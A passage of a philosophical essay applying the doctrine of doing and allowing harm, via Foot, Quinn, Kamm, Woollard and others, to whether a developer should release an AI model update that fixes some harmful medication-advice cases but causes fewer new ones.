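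But anyone who doubts that doing harm is harder to justify will also doubt that rights against interference are stronger. Quinn offered a reason to think they are, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. Suppose a man is trapped on a road, and a rescuer can reach other people in danger only by driving over him. If the rescuer may do so whenever the others would gain more than the man would lose, the man's refusal never makes any difference. The rescuer can ignore it when the others would gain more, and may not drive over him anyway when they would gain less. Quinn concludes that under such a rule the man's body is not "in any interesting moral sense his". It seems to belong to the community, which may use it wherever it does the most good.

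Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this defence is arbitrary. If people need some rights that can withstand the greater needs of others, why should those be rights against interference? Quinn's argument would equally support a rule that gives rights over the upper half of the body precedence over rights over the lower half.

Fiona Woollard (2013), in *If This Is My Body*, agrees that Quinn's argument is incomplete and tries to complete it. She argues that something belongs to me only if I am protected against imposition, her term for other people's actions or needs intruding on what is mine. If anyone may take a car apart whenever they need to, it isn't really my car. Blair quotes her as saying in her later book that the car isn't mine either if I have to check whether anyone needs it more before I drive it to work. The doctrine combines a constraint against doing harm, which protects me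 from other people's actions, with a permission to allow harm, which protects me from their needs. A rule that favoured the upper half of the body would not be an equally good alternative, because it would leave my legs and my car unprotected.

The permission to allow harm does little to justify withholding a finished update, because releasing it would take almost nothing that belongs to the developer. Woollard also thinks that people must make substantial sacrifices for strangers in emergencies and contribute regularly to those in continuing need. On her view, a developer would have trouble defending a decision to shelve an update that harmed nobody, so its reason for keeping the old version has to be protecting the 200.

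Woollard also needs an account of what counts as doing harm. Roughly, someone does harm if her behaviour is part of the sequence of events leading to it, and allows harm if her behaviour is only a background condition. The absence of something is usually a background condition unless it is surprising. Blair objects that in a war where bombs often suck the oxygen out of the air, suffocation would no longer be surprising. Woollard's account would then imply that a bomber merely allows people to suffocate, which is plainly false. This is a problem for where Woollard draws the line between doing and allowing harm, but not for her explanation of why the line matters.

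In *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, Frances Kamm compares what victims lose when they are killed and when they are let die. A person who is let die loses only the life she would have had with the rescuer's help, while a murder victim usually loses a life she would have had without the murderer. Kamm thinks we have a stronger claim against another person to what we have independently of that person than to that person's help. She denies that the reason not to kill is to avoid making the world worse, because killing someone against her will is wrong even when death would be good for her.

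Samuel Scheffler's argument starts from the agent rather than the victim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that accepting any moral requirement means taking charge of one's own conduct, and so treating what one does as especially important. Someone who judged her own acts only by their results would be treating herself as a tool for producing good outcomes. If he is right, people who hold one another responsible must draw some line between doing and allowing harm, but the argument doesn't establish exactly where the line falls or how much it matters.

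### Two drownings in a bathtub

James Rachels (1975), in *Active and Passive Euthanasia*, tried to show that the distinction between killing and letting die has no weight by comparing two cases that differ only in that respect. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he comes in, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head back under if necessary. Rachels thinks that Jones behaves no better than Smith. He argues that "I only let him die" would be at least a partial defence if letting die were in itself less bad than killing, but that it is no defence at all. He suggests that killing seems worse because the killings we hear about usually have worse motives.

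Foot accepts that the two men are equally bad. Jones had a duty to save the child, and there is no particular reason to think that breaking it is less bad than breaking the duty not to kill. But Foot points out that some circumstances can outweigh a duty to aid without outweighing a duty not to injure, as in the case of the drug and the gas. Quinn's distinction between justification and badness leads to the same answer. Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so both fall short of what is required, and we can't tell from comparing them whether killing requires more justification than letting die.

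Shelly Kagan, though himself a critic of the doctrine, argued that Rachels's method is flawed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Rachels assumes that if a factor matters morally, it must make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. This would follow if each factor added or subtracted a fixed amount, but factors might combine differently, such as by multiplication. And if one pair could show that killing is no worse than letting die, another pair in which killing seems much worse would show the opposite. Kagan's objection also counts against assuming that λ is the same for every update, because the extra weight of doing harm may depend on the circumstances.

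Kamm denies that Smith and Jones are morally alike. In her "Post-Efforts Test", she considers how much we may make each of them give up if that would still save the child. She thinks that we may kill Smith if necessary, but that we may not kill Jones, or even shoot off one of his arms to make him reach out with the other. One might reply that Jones bears only part of the responsibility, because an accident put the child in danger. Kamm answers that if two killers had acted together and only one were available to help, we could demand the full sacrifice from him. Her argument depends on the judgement that we may not treat Jones as harshly as Smith, so anyone who rejects that judgement has no reason to accept the argument.

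### Bennett's challenge

Jonathan Bennett argued that the distinction between doing and allowing harm, properly understood, has no moral weight in itself. Roughly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, an agent does harm if most of the ways she could have behaved would not have led to it, and allows harm if most of them would. If I pour salt on a slug, I kill it, because it would have survived almost anything else I might have done. If I fail to move a slug out of the path of a car, I allow it to die, because most of my other options would also have left it there. But the number of ways I could have avoided the death doesn't seem to matter morally. Bennett thought that killing seems worse because it is usually easier to avoid, and that the difference disappears when killing and letting die are equally hard to avoid.

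For a developer with an update ready, the two kinds of harm are about equally easy to avoid, so on Bennett's view λ would be 1. Bennett also rejected the idea that someone who could have prevented a harm is like someone who had nothing to do with it. A developer that keeps the old version has decided that the 600 will keep receiving dangerous advice.

Critics replied that Bennett puts the line in the wrong place. In one of Quinn's examples, if Henry stays still, dust will settle and complete an electric circuit, causing an explosion that kills Bill. Almost any movement would prevent this, so on Bennett's account Henry does harm by staying still, although he seems merely to let Bill die. If a motion detector controls the explosion instead, almost any movement kills Bill, so on Bennett's account Henry would merely allow the death by waving his arm. Bennett answered that people can kill by staying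 still. For example, if I find myself sitting on someone's chest and don't move, I suffocate her.

Howard-Snyder's counterexample is harder to answer. An assassin, Sassan, shoots Victor while another assassin waits to shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. On Bennett's account, Sassan merely allows the death, because Victor would have died whatever Sassan did, short of shooting the other assassin. But Sassan pulled the trigger and killed Victor. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the debate, traces the mistake to the assumption that a person who does harm must make the difference to whether it happens.

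The same point applies to the 400 users whom both versions would injure. They suffer no new harm, but if giving dangerous advice counts as doing harm, the new version would do harm to them just as Sassan does to Victor. That harm need not count against the update. In an example from Foot, a man is stuck in the mouth of a flooding cave, and he and the potholers trapped behind him will all drown. Foot thinks it reasonable for the potholers to blast him out, because he will die anyway and they can survive.

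The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describe how Woollard would repair Bennett's account. She would ask whether Sassan would have pulled the trigger if he had moved in most of the other ways open to him. He would not have, so he does harm. Woollard has also argued that Bennett's distinction does matter morally.

Bennett and Kagan both argued more generally that no account of the distinction between doing and allowing harm can both match our intuitions and matter morally. Quinn, Woollard and Kamm have tried to give such an account. Bennett's argument that the distinction is morally unimportant depends on his own account of it, so the argument fails if that account is wrong.

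### If only outcomes count

Consequentialists don't need to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Alastair Norcross, in *Comparing Harms*, imagines a vast number of people whose headaches will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. For a consequentialist, whether to kill depends on which world is better, the one with the headaches or the one with the death. By the same test, λ is 1 and the developer in the million-user example should release the update.

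Side effects such as lost trust could still change the answer. Some users might hear about the new injuries, stop following the model's sound advice and come to harm. The update prevents 400 injuries on balance, so a consequentialist would reject it if these side effects caused more than 400 injuries, which is more than two for each of the 200 new ones.

Consequentialists can also point to a paradox in the doctrine. *Doing, Allowing, and Disabling* explains how Robert Nozick set it up. If killing innocent people is so horrible that morality should prohibit it, then apparently we should aim to have as few such killings as possible. Yet many defenders of the prohibition think it wrong to kill one innocent person even to stop someone else killing several. A right can reasonably outweigh other people's convenience, but it is harder to see why it should outweigh several equally important rights.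 Kamm sees the duty not to kill as respect for a person's inviolability, so it limits what others may do to her rather than requiring them to minimise the number of killings. This answer is consistent, but it won't persuade a consequentialist, who wants to know why this limit matters more than the lives that breaking it would save.

Rejecting the doctrine also has unwelcome consequences. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, morality would become either far more permissive, letting us kill to protect our personal projects, or far more demanding, requiring constant sacrifice to save strangers. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, Rachels (1979) defends the "Equivalence Thesis", that letting people die is just as bad as killing them. If a developer appeals to this thesis to justify releasing the update, it can't be relaxed about the 400 people the new version still harms, because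 leaving them exposed to dangerous advice would be as serious as poisoning them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Kamm tests the consequentialist view with equal numbers. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could divert it towards five others. Kamm thinks it clear that the bystander must not do so. If λ were 1, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander diverted the trolley. An update that fixed 200 injuries and caused 200 equally bad ones would pose the same choice. A consequentialist could object to the disruption that any update causes, but the trolley example involves no such disruption. If Kamm's judgement is right, λ is above 1, though the example doesn't show by how much.

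### Bad advice and the size of λ

The arguments for the doctrine apply to more than deaths. Foot thinks we may not take people's property even when we have no duty to help them keep it, and Woollard extends the protection to anything that belongs to a person. This covers injuries from a wrong dose and savings lost through a model's bad financial advice. Whether it covers a job applicant whom the old version of a screening model would have recommended and the new version rejects is less clear. The job never belonged to her, though the rejection may be a serious setback.

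Advice raises a further difficulty because it harms people only if they follow it. Woollard notes that we don't usually say someone has done harm if the sequence leading to it "ran wholly through another's independent will". But people who act on false information don't choose what happens to them. Foot mentions merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous. Their customers chose to cook with it, yet Foot says the merchants would count as murderers both morally and legally. A user who trusts a wrong dose, like those customers, doesn't know the danger, but unlike the merchants, the developer may not know which answers are wrong. A user who reads a clear warning and takes the dose anyway has made more of a choice.

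None of these philosophers gives a value for λ, but Foot's examples suggest a lower limit for deaths. If it is wrong to make a gas that saves five people and kills one, λ must be above 5. If the injuries in the example were deaths, the update would fail, because it fixes only three for each new one. The limit seems to be lower for property. Foot cites Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading, where exceptional circumstances override the owner's right. λ may therefore have to rise with the seriousness of the harm, and its value for injuries from a wrong dose may fall between its values for a lost house and a death.

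Quinn's argument about the trapped man sets a much weaker limit. Any λ above 1 gives the man some say over his body, but at 1.1 his refusal would count only when the others stood to gain barely more than he would lose. Quinn thought that doing harm takes much more justification than that, but his argument about the body doesn't show how much more. Woollard says that something can still belong to me even if others may sometimes take it, so her defence fits a finite λ or a threshold and doesn't require a ban.

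Foot didn't argue for a ban either. She said she hadn't shown that we may never injure one person to aid others, and she thought we might judge differently when a great many people were involved. That view would fit a threshold if the total number of people matters, or a very large finite λ if only the ratio matters. Foot later noted that one could think nothing justifies torture or deliberately killing the innocent. That ban wouldn't cover an update's side effects, because the developer doesn't harm anyone deliberately.

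Kamm's account affects which new harms get extra weight. She argues that ending one's own aid to someone is morally close to never having given it. Suppose 150 of the 200 newly harmed people would have taken the same wrong dose without a model to ask, and the old version's advice prevented this. They lose only what the developer's help gave them, so their injuries should weigh little more than unfixed ones. The other 50 would have read the correct dose on the packet, so they lose something they had independently of the developer. If λ is 5 for those 50 and 1 for the other 150, the new harms count as much as 400 unfixed ones (50 × 5 + 150), and the developer should release the update because it fixes 600. If λ is 5 for all 200, the new harms count as much as 1,000 unfixed ones, and the developer should keep the old version. To apply Kamm's account, a developer would have to know what its users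 would have done without any model, which it can't learn by comparing the two versions.

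## Does releasing an update do harm, and does keeping the old model only allow it?

The doctrine of doing and allowing supports a higher λ only if releasing the update does harm to the 200 and keeping the old version merely allows harm to the 600. The developer built the old version and still runs it, so the developer isn't a bystander when that version gives someone a dangerous dose, even though keeping it naturally seems, unlike a release, like doing nothing.

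Whether releasing the update requires an action also can't matter much. Suppose the update goes out automatically at midnight unless an engineer cancels it. Releasing it then requires no action, but it would be odd if automating the release could turn doing harm into allowing it. Foot separated the distinction between doing and allowing from the one between action and inaction with the example of an actor who spoils a performance, rather than allowing it to be spoiled, by failing to turn up. On her account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, people do harm by starting a harmful sequence of events or by keeping one going that would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm by failing to stop such a sequence or by removing an obstacle that was holding it back.

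A developer could be related to its users' injuries in any of these ways. Philosophers have explored the differences through examples of trolleys, poisoned teapots and safety nets, and Woollard has examined how the doctrine applies to driverless cars. None of them was writing about model updates, so the conclusions here about the million users are extensions of their arguments.

### The driver and the bystander

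In Foot's best-known example, a runaway tram is heading for five workmen. The driver can't stop it, but he can steer it onto a second track, where it will kill one. Foot thinks he should. He has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and since he can't fulfil both, he should do the least injury he can.

If the developer is like the driver, it does harm whichever version it runs. The old version injures 1,000 people and the new one 600, so the developer should release the update. This is the same conclusion as when λ is 1.

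In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) thinks that a trolley driver who runs into five people by "just sitting there, doing nothing" still kills them. A developer that leaves the old version running might likewise be doing harm without taking any action.

Thomson then changed the example. The driver has fainted, and a bystander is standing next to a switch that would turn the trolley. If he throws it, he kills one person, and if he doesn't, he lets five die but kills nobody. Thomson thought he may throw it, which means killing one isn't always worse than letting five die.

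According to the encyclopedia, Derek Parfit used this example to argue that it makes no moral difference which group a threat is already heading towards. Kamm's trolley case with five people on each track was a reply to Parfit. On Parfit's view, the bystander could just as well turn the trolley from one group of five to the other. Kamm concludes that if the bystander may turn the trolley from five people towards one, this is permissible despite the moral difference between killing and letting die.

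Together, the two examples put λ between 1 and 5. It is above 1 if the bystander may not cause five deaths to prevent five others, and at most 5 if he may cause one death to prevent five. The update's break-even value of 3 falls inside that range, so a developer in the bystander's position still wouldn't know whether to release it.

The upper limit is also in dispute, because Thomson later changed her mind about the bystander. Kamm (2013) explains Thomson's reasoning in *Who Turned the Trolley?* Suppose the bystander could also turn the trolley onto himself. Few people would do so, and morality doesn't require it. Thomson argued that a bystander who wouldn't make that sacrifice can't decently impose it on someone else, even when he can't turn the trolley onto himself. For a developer, the sacrifice might be hiring pharmacists to check every answer about dosage. If it wouldn't do that to protect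 the 600, Thomson's argument suggests that it isn't permitted to protect them by releasing an update that harms the 200.

Kamm replies that we may often impose losses on others that we wouldn't bear ourselves. I may refuse to give up a life preserver that I need, even if it would save five people. But if I don't need it, I may throw it to the five instead of to one other person, who then drowns. This shows that Thomson's principle is too broad, because the principle would forbid throwing the life preserver to the five. But as Kamm acknowledges, I let the one person die in this case, so it doesn't prove that the bystander may kill.

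### Is an update more like a switch or a bomb?

Kamm thinks some ways of killing fewer people are wrong even for a driver who will otherwise kill five. The driver may not topple a heavy man off a bridge to block the trolley. He also may not stop it with a bomb if a fragment would kill someone nearby, although that death would be a side effect, just like the death on the other track if he turned the trolley.

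An update seems closer to the bomb, or to the hospital gas in Foot's earlier example, than to the switch. In the switch case, the same trolley that would have hit the five hits the one. With an update, the old version's wrong answers disappear and the new version produces others, so nothing passes from the 600 to the 200. One could still treat the developer's medication service as the trolley and say that retraining sends its errors towards different people. If the bomb is the better comparison, though, Kamm's judgement about it implies a λ above 5 for deaths, even for a developer that does harm either way.

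Kamm also thinks it can matter where the trolley is already going. Suppose a driver has stopped at a crossroads where his trolley will kill many people if it stays. He can go left and kill Jim or go right and kill Joe, and Kamm thinks he might toss a coin. But if the trolley is already heading for Joe, she doubts that he may toss a coin to decide whether to turn it towards Jim. A developer choosing which of two models to launch as its first product is like the driver stopped at the crossroads. A developer considering an update is like the driver already heading for Joe, so it may need a reason to switch models even when both would harm the same number of people, which would put λ slightly above 1.

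Unlike Foot's driver, the developer can also stop. It could prevent the model from answering questions about medication at all. Some users would then take wrong doses that the model would have prevented, but the developer would be withholding aid rather than giving dangerous advice. Suppose this would leave 2,000 people injured, compared with 600 under the new version. If a harm done weighs three times as much as a harm allowed, the 600 count as 1,800, and releasing the update is better than switching the answers off. If it weighs four times as much, the 600 count as 2,400, and the developer should switch the answers off. Anyone who classes both versions as doing harm must also consider this option.

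### Letting oneself do harm

Perhaps the developer did harm only when it released the old version, and is now failing to stop what it started. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. In an example the encyclopedia takes from Jason Hanna, a woman put poison in a teapot this morning. A man will drink from it this afternoon and die unless she warns him. If she says nothing, she will have killed him by what she did this morning, and this afternoon she will only have failed to prevent his death.

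Hanna adds two variants:

- The poisoner can either warn the man or save five strangers from drowning. It seems that she must warn him, though normally she should save five people rather than one.
- Five people are about to drink the tea, and she can reach them only by driving over an innocent person who lies unconscious on a narrow mountain road. It seems that she may not, though if she had to kill either one person or five, she should kill the one.

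The first variant suggests that letting oneself do harm is harder to justify than allowing other harm. The second suggests that letting oneself do harm is easier to justify than doing harm now.

Thomson reached a similar view by imagining a surgeon who has carelessly given five patients a drug that destroys their organs. He could save them by cutting up a healthy young man for his organs, but the man refuses. If the five die, the surgeon will have killed five people instead of one, but Thomson was sure he still may not operate, even if he poisoned them deliberately and now repents. She found this puzzling and asked, "Why should the present tense matter so much?"

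Ingmar Persson says that to explain cases like these, we have to choose between two principles. A "present-self-focus" gives special importance to what I do now, and a "self-other divide" gives special importance to whatever comes from my own agency, past or present. Persson rejects both. He finds it mysterious that the present should matter so much, and thinks it self-indulgent to care more about my own violations of rights than about the same violations by other people. Hanna's variants add to the problem for defenders of the doctrine, who seem to need both principles to explain them. The victim in the first variant matters more because the poisoner endangered him, and the person on the road matters more because the poisoner would be killing him now.

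Unruh, in *Letting Climate Change* (2021), argues that letting oneself do harm is a non-standard way of allowing harm, in which one's own agency still matters. She thinks such cases are less rare than the teapot example makes them seem. For example, past carbon emissions will harm future people unless those responsible act now to limit the damage. Keeping a flawed model in use has much the same structure.

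On Unruh's view, λ would be above 1 but lower than if the developer had nothing to do with the 600 injuries. Let an ordinary allowed harm weigh 1, a harm that one lets oneself do weigh s, and a harm that one does now weigh d. The unfixed harms in the example are harms that the developer lets itself do, so

λ = d / s.

If d is 6 and s is 1, then λ is 6 and the developer should keep the old version. But the developer made the model that injures the 600, and if that raises s to 3, then λ is 2 and the developer should release the update.

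Hanna's own variants don't support such a low value. If the poisoner must warn one man rather than save five strangers, s is above 5. If she may not drive over one person to warn five, d is more than five times s, so λ is above 5. These figures concern deaths, and they assume that s and d stay the same from case to case, which Kagan's objection to Rachels gives reason to doubt. But they show that having caused the old harms doesn't by itself bring λ down to 1. A developer can have a very strong duty to fix its model and still not be allowed to fix it by injuring other people.

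Kamm's view of a different case favours the update more. She imagines that the driver has been thrown from his trolley and has landed next to a switch. Like the poisoner, he started the threat and can now only let it run or stop it, but Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley from five people towards one. He would be redirecting a danger, whereas the poisoner would have to run over someone in the way. So the verdict on an update again depends on whether it redirects an old danger or creates a new one.

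The 600 may also have a stronger claim because they are potential victims of the same developer as the 200. On a common defence of the doctrine, I am responsible for the rights I violate, so I shouldn't violate one to stop someone else violating several. That doesn't explain why I shouldn't violate one right to avoid violating several myself. Steuwer (2023), in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases the prohibition on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims. The developer appears to have that relation to both groups, so anyone defending the doctrine this way would have to explain why the 200 have the stronger claim.

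### Taking away a safety net

Some new harms happen because the new version no longer does something the old one did. Suppose the old version showed a warning to call an ambulance whenever a user described the symptoms of an overdose, and the update drops this warning. If a user then dies at home, the update has removed a protection against an overdose the user had already taken, whereas a version that recommends a fatal dose creates the danger itself.

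For Foot, removing an obstacle to harm is a way of allowing it. But the examples that the encyclopedia collects don't all fit. A man jumps from a burning building towards a net, and his enemy pulls the net away. The enemy seems to kill him. A doctor takes one patient off a respirator to save five others with it, and she seems only to let the first patient die. Jeff McMahan proposed three questions to tell such cases apart:

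- Did the person who removes the protection also provide it?
- Does the protection sustain itself, or does it need more from the person who provides it?
- Is it already working, or not yet?

On McMahan's account, someone who removes a protection merely allows harm if she provided it and it either needs more from her or isn't working yet. Otherwise, she does harm. The enemy does harm because he did not provide the net. The doctor allows harm because she provided the respirator and it needs further attention.

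By these tests, the developer merely allows harm when it drops the overdose warning from a model on its own servers, because it provided the warning and has to keep the model running for the warning to appear. The answer would be different if a hospital had added the warning in its own instructions to the model, and the new version didn't follow them. Then the developer, like the man's enemy, would be removing a protection that somebody else had provided.

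Hanging is a problem case for McMahan's account. If the executioner owns the trapdoor, he provides the support the condemned man is standing on, so opening it may count as merely letting the man die. Samuel Rickless, who classes removing a protection as allowing harm, says the gallows is different because the man was in no danger until the trapdoor opened. This suggests checking whether a person harmed after an update was already in danger before the model responded. Someone who has taken an overdose is already in danger when the model fails to warn her, but someone whom the new version talks into a dangerous dose was not, so her injury can't be classed as merely allowed on the grounds that the developer removed a protection.

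Others think that removing a protection is neither doing harm nor allowing it. Matthew Hanser calls it preventing people from being saved. He thinks it is morally like allowing harm, as long as the resource the victim needs belongs to the person who removes it. Timothy Hall thinks the verdict depends largely on who has a right to the resource, so a developer would have to ask whether its users have a right to the warning. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland think people must sacrifice more to avoid removing a protection than to avoid merely allowing harm, but less than to avoid doing harm.

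Whether to release an update can depend on which of these views is right. Suppose 120 of the 200 newly harmed people receive a wrong dose and 80 lose a warning that would have saved them from injury. Suppose also that each wrong dose counts as much as four unfixed harms. If a lost warning counts as much as one, as McMahan's tests suggest, the new harms total 560 (120 × 4 + 80), which is less than the 600 unfixed harms, so the developer should release the update. If a lost warning counts as much as two, as it might on Barry and Øverland's view, the new harms total 640, so the developer should keep the old version.

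Giving lost warnings extra weight might have the unwelcome side effect of making developers hesitate to add a warning that they could never remove. The essay *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises a similar problem using an example of McMahan's, in which you phone your financial adviser to stop a donation that would save a life but that he wrongly thinks you want to make. If stopping it counts as killing, the essay points out, people should be careful about setting up automatic donations, because cancelling them would be more serious than never having donated.

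### Rolling an update back

Suppose the developer gives new harms a λ of 5 but releases the update by mistake. By its own standard, it should have kept the old version. Should it now go back?

A rollback is itself an update, from the new version to the old one. It would fix the 200 cases and newly harm the 600, so its break-even value is 200 divided by 600, or one third, and it cannot be justified at any λ of 1 or more. The developer should not have released the update, but it should not reverse the update now. If the developer instead keeps using the old version as the baseline for new harms, it should roll back, which would injure 400 more people than keeping the update.

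Hanna's poisoner case suggests that the developer should leave the update in place. The poisoner may not kill someone now to undo what she did this morning, and by rolling back the update, the developer would expose 600 people to dangerous advice to undo its own mistake. McMahan's tests would class the rollback as allowing harm if it only took away a benefit the developer had provided, but it also puts back into service a model that gives those people wrong doses. Similarly, a bystander who turns the trolley towards one person and then back towards the five kills the five, even though he has only returned it to its original track.

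This seems less convincing if the developer reverses the update after an hour. The developer could then treat the release and rollback as a single failed test, with the old version as the starting point throughout. The philosophical examples don't show how long such a test can last before the new version becomes the starting point. The problem also disappears when the new version causes more harm than the old one, because every λ between 1 and the rollback's break-even value then supports rolling back.

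### When a machine acts in between

In all these examples a person turns the trolley or removes the net. But no one at the developer writes a model's dangerous answer, and employees may never read the request that prompted it. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* discusses a similar gap in the case of driverless cars, between people's actions and the harm that results. The prohibition on doing harm protects us from other agents. Lightning is not an agent, so it does not violate anyone's rights. It is unclear whether a driverless car is more like lightning or more like a driver.

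Woollard discusses Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, who argue that autonomous machines aren't agents because they lack the consciousness that beliefs and desires require. She also discusses Christian List, who thinks that a car could have beliefs in the way a company can, and that engineers might one day build morally responsible cars. Woollard suspects that there may be no single correct answer yet, and that society may need conventions about when a person counts as doing what a machine does. She thinks such conventions could be legitimate, since our view of ordinary cars may also rest partly on convention. The law could help establish them for AI models.

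Woollard does rule out the answer that the prohibition on doing harm doesn't apply to machines. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. If the car stops, the passenger will die. Woollard thinks the car must stop, as a human driver must, and that the simplest explanation is that driving on would be doing harm. On this view, the developer of a model that gives out dangerous doses can't excuse this by saying that only a machine was involved.

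It is harder to say when the harm counts as the developer's doing. Quinn thought that a person does harm through an object if he controls it and intends what it does. In his example, a man on a train sees someone on the track but chooses not to pull the emergency cord, because he wants to reach five people who need rescuing. Quinn says the man kills the person on the track. Woollard thinks that control and intention are neither sufficient nor necessary. If I see a log rolling towards my enemy and gladly fail to block it, I don't do the harm, although I could have stopped the log and wanted it to hit him. If my car skids towards a pedestrian and I am too frightened to swerve, I do harm without intending any. She suggests that the cases differ because people identify a driver closely with her car.

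A developer doesn't intend its model to give wrong doses, so on Quinn's account the resulting injuries would probably not count as harm the developer does, under either version of the model. Woollard's example of the skidding car leaves room for counting them. That depends on whether anyone's relation to a model is like a driver's relation to a car, and the answer may vary with who is running the model.

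Woollard also asks what we may require of a machine that could prevent harm. Geoff Keeling imagines a driverless car that can save a crowd of pedestrians by accelerating into a skidding motorcyclist, which would kill him. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require this. Woollard asks who would bear the demand if the car is empty. The car has no life to protect, and its programmers have to decide how it will behave either way, so requiring them to make it accelerate need not demand more of them than requiring them to make it brake. Similarly, a developer has to choose which version its servers run. To defend keeping the old one, it would have to argue that switching would wrong the 200, not that switching would demand too much.

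### Hosted and downloaded models

People use some models over the internet, on the developer's servers, and download others to run on their own machines. Woollard doesn't discuss this difference, but it matters for each of the classifications above.

The developer of a hosted model is in a position much like the driver's. Its computers produce every answer, and it chooses which version to run and could switch the model off today. Woollard reports Sven Nyholm's argument that if people can adjust a machine's settings and turn it off, we should see it as acting under their supervision and hold them responsible. In Foot's terms, the developer keeps the harmful sequence going, which is a way of doing harm. The dangerous advice that the 600 would receive next month hasn't been given yet, and each answer may be a new act by the developer.

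If so, keeping the old version on the servers does harm rather than merely allowing it, and the doctrine gives the 200 no special protection. λ would be 1, or slightly higher if Kamm is right that a moving trolley needs a reason to change course. A defender of a high λ could still appeal to the bomb and argue that the update creates a new danger, but she could no longer claim that the developer would avoid doing harm by doing nothing.

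The developer of a downloaded model is closer to the poisoner. It has already published the weights, and other people now run them. It can't switch off or replace the old version, but it can warn people about the medication advice, just as the poisoner can warn the man about the tea. A warning could prevent some of the 600 injuries without causing any of the 200, so the developer should give one whether or not it publishes a new version.

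Publishing new weights also changes nothing for a user until somebody chooses to install them. Suppose half of each group switches. The update then fixes 300 cases and newly harms 100 people, so the break-even value is still 3. But the new injuries now depend on the users' choice to switch. If the developer told them which answers got worse, they could have stayed with the old version, so it is less natural to say that the developer injured them. Users of a hosted model may have no such choice, because the developer can replace the old version overnight.

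Many people use downloadable models through a company that runs the weights on its own servers and sells access to an app. The original developer can't make that company update the model. The company decides which version its customers get, so if either the developer or the company is in the driver's position, it is the company.

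## Does it matter that nobody knows in advance who will be harmed?

Unlike a trolley driver, who can see the people on the track, a developer that releases the update can't name the 200 people it will injure, and those people don't know it will injure them. Whether this matters may depend on how the new harms are spread among the million users. They might fall at random, or they might fall only among the 50,000 people who use the model in one language, because the new version is worse at dosage questions in that language.

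| Version of the example | Users | Injured under old version | Injured under new version | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random: everyone | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 600 | 0.1% → 0.06% |
| Concentrated: users of the language | 50,000 | 25 | 225 | 0.05% → 0.45% |
| Concentrated: everyone else | 950,000 | 975 | 375 | 0.103% → 0.039% |

In both versions, the update fixes 600 harms and causes 200 new ones. Someone who simply multiplies the expected number of new harms by λ will treat the versions alike and release the update if λ is below 3. Keeling (2019) explains the reasoning behind this approach in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Standard decision theory weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability, and that value can already reflect whether somebody was killed or allowed to die. Uncertainty means we have to consider probabilities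 too, but we still have to decide how much worse one kind of harm is than another.

The two versions differ ex ante, in the risk each person faces before the outcome is known. In the random version, every user's risk falls, so everyone could accept the update in advance out of self-interest. In the concentrated version, users of the language would be accepting nine times their old risk for other people's benefit. The versions look the same ex post, when we consider who is actually harmed, because in both of them 200 people are injured who would otherwise have been safe.

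### Complaints before and after the outcome

The disagreement over which standpoint to take is sharpest among contractualists. Following T. M. Scanlon, they hold that an act is right if and only if the agent can justify it to every person it affects. Each person may object only on her own behalf, so many small complaints never add up to outweigh one large one (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). They would therefore cure Ann of a terminal illness rather than spare any number of other people a mild headache.

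Rüger takes his main example from Johann Frick's *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). A virus will kill a million children unless we give them all one of these vaccines:

- The paralysing vaccine saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- The chancy vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete protection and a 0.1% chance of none.
- The gene-dependent vaccine protects 999,000 children completely and does nothing for 1,000 others, whom we have already identified by their genes.

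Ex post contractualists look at how badly off someone will end up. With the chancy vaccine, at least one child will almost certainly die, and dying is worse than losing the use of a leg, so they would choose the paralysing vaccine. Ex ante contractualists discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm is. A child's complaint against the chancy vaccine is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain death, and weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis.

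Frick defends the ex ante view by considering a single child. Suppose a healthy life is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The chancy vaccine then has an expected value of 9.99 for her and the paralysing one 8, so anyone who cared only about Ann would give her the chancy one. The same is true of every other child, so we could tell each of them beforehand that we were doing what was best for her. We could not say that to the 1,000 children whom the gene-dependent vaccine is certain to fail, and Frick would reject that vaccine even though it has the same expected number of deaths as the chancy one.

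By this reasoning, the developer should release the random update and withhold the concentrated one. The concentrated update would add 0.4 percentage points to the risk faced by each user of the language, while keeping the old version would deny each other person a reduction of only about 0.06 points. Each user of the language therefore has a stronger complaint than anyone else, and on this view the weaker complaints of the 950,000 other people can't be added together to outweigh it.

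The size of the affected group therefore matters. Suppose all the new harms fall within a group of g users and all the fixes fall outside it. Each member's risk rises by 200 / g, and everyone else's falls by 600 / (1,000,000 − g). The two changes are equal in size when g is 250,000. Ex ante contractualism would block the update if g were smaller than that and allow it if g were larger. No single value of λ can express this view, because the verdict changes with g while the numbers of fixed and new harms stay the same.

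Ex post contractualism gives the same answer in both versions. An injury is as bad for one of the 200 as for one of the 600, so the strongest complaints on each side are equal. Scanlon breaks such ties by counting complaints, which favors the 600, though other contractualists dispute his argument for doing so. But suppose a contractualist also accepts the doctrine of doing and allowing, and counts a complaint about a new injury as slightly stronger than one about an unfixed injury. The complaints would no longer be tied, so a single new injury would block an update that fixed a thousand.

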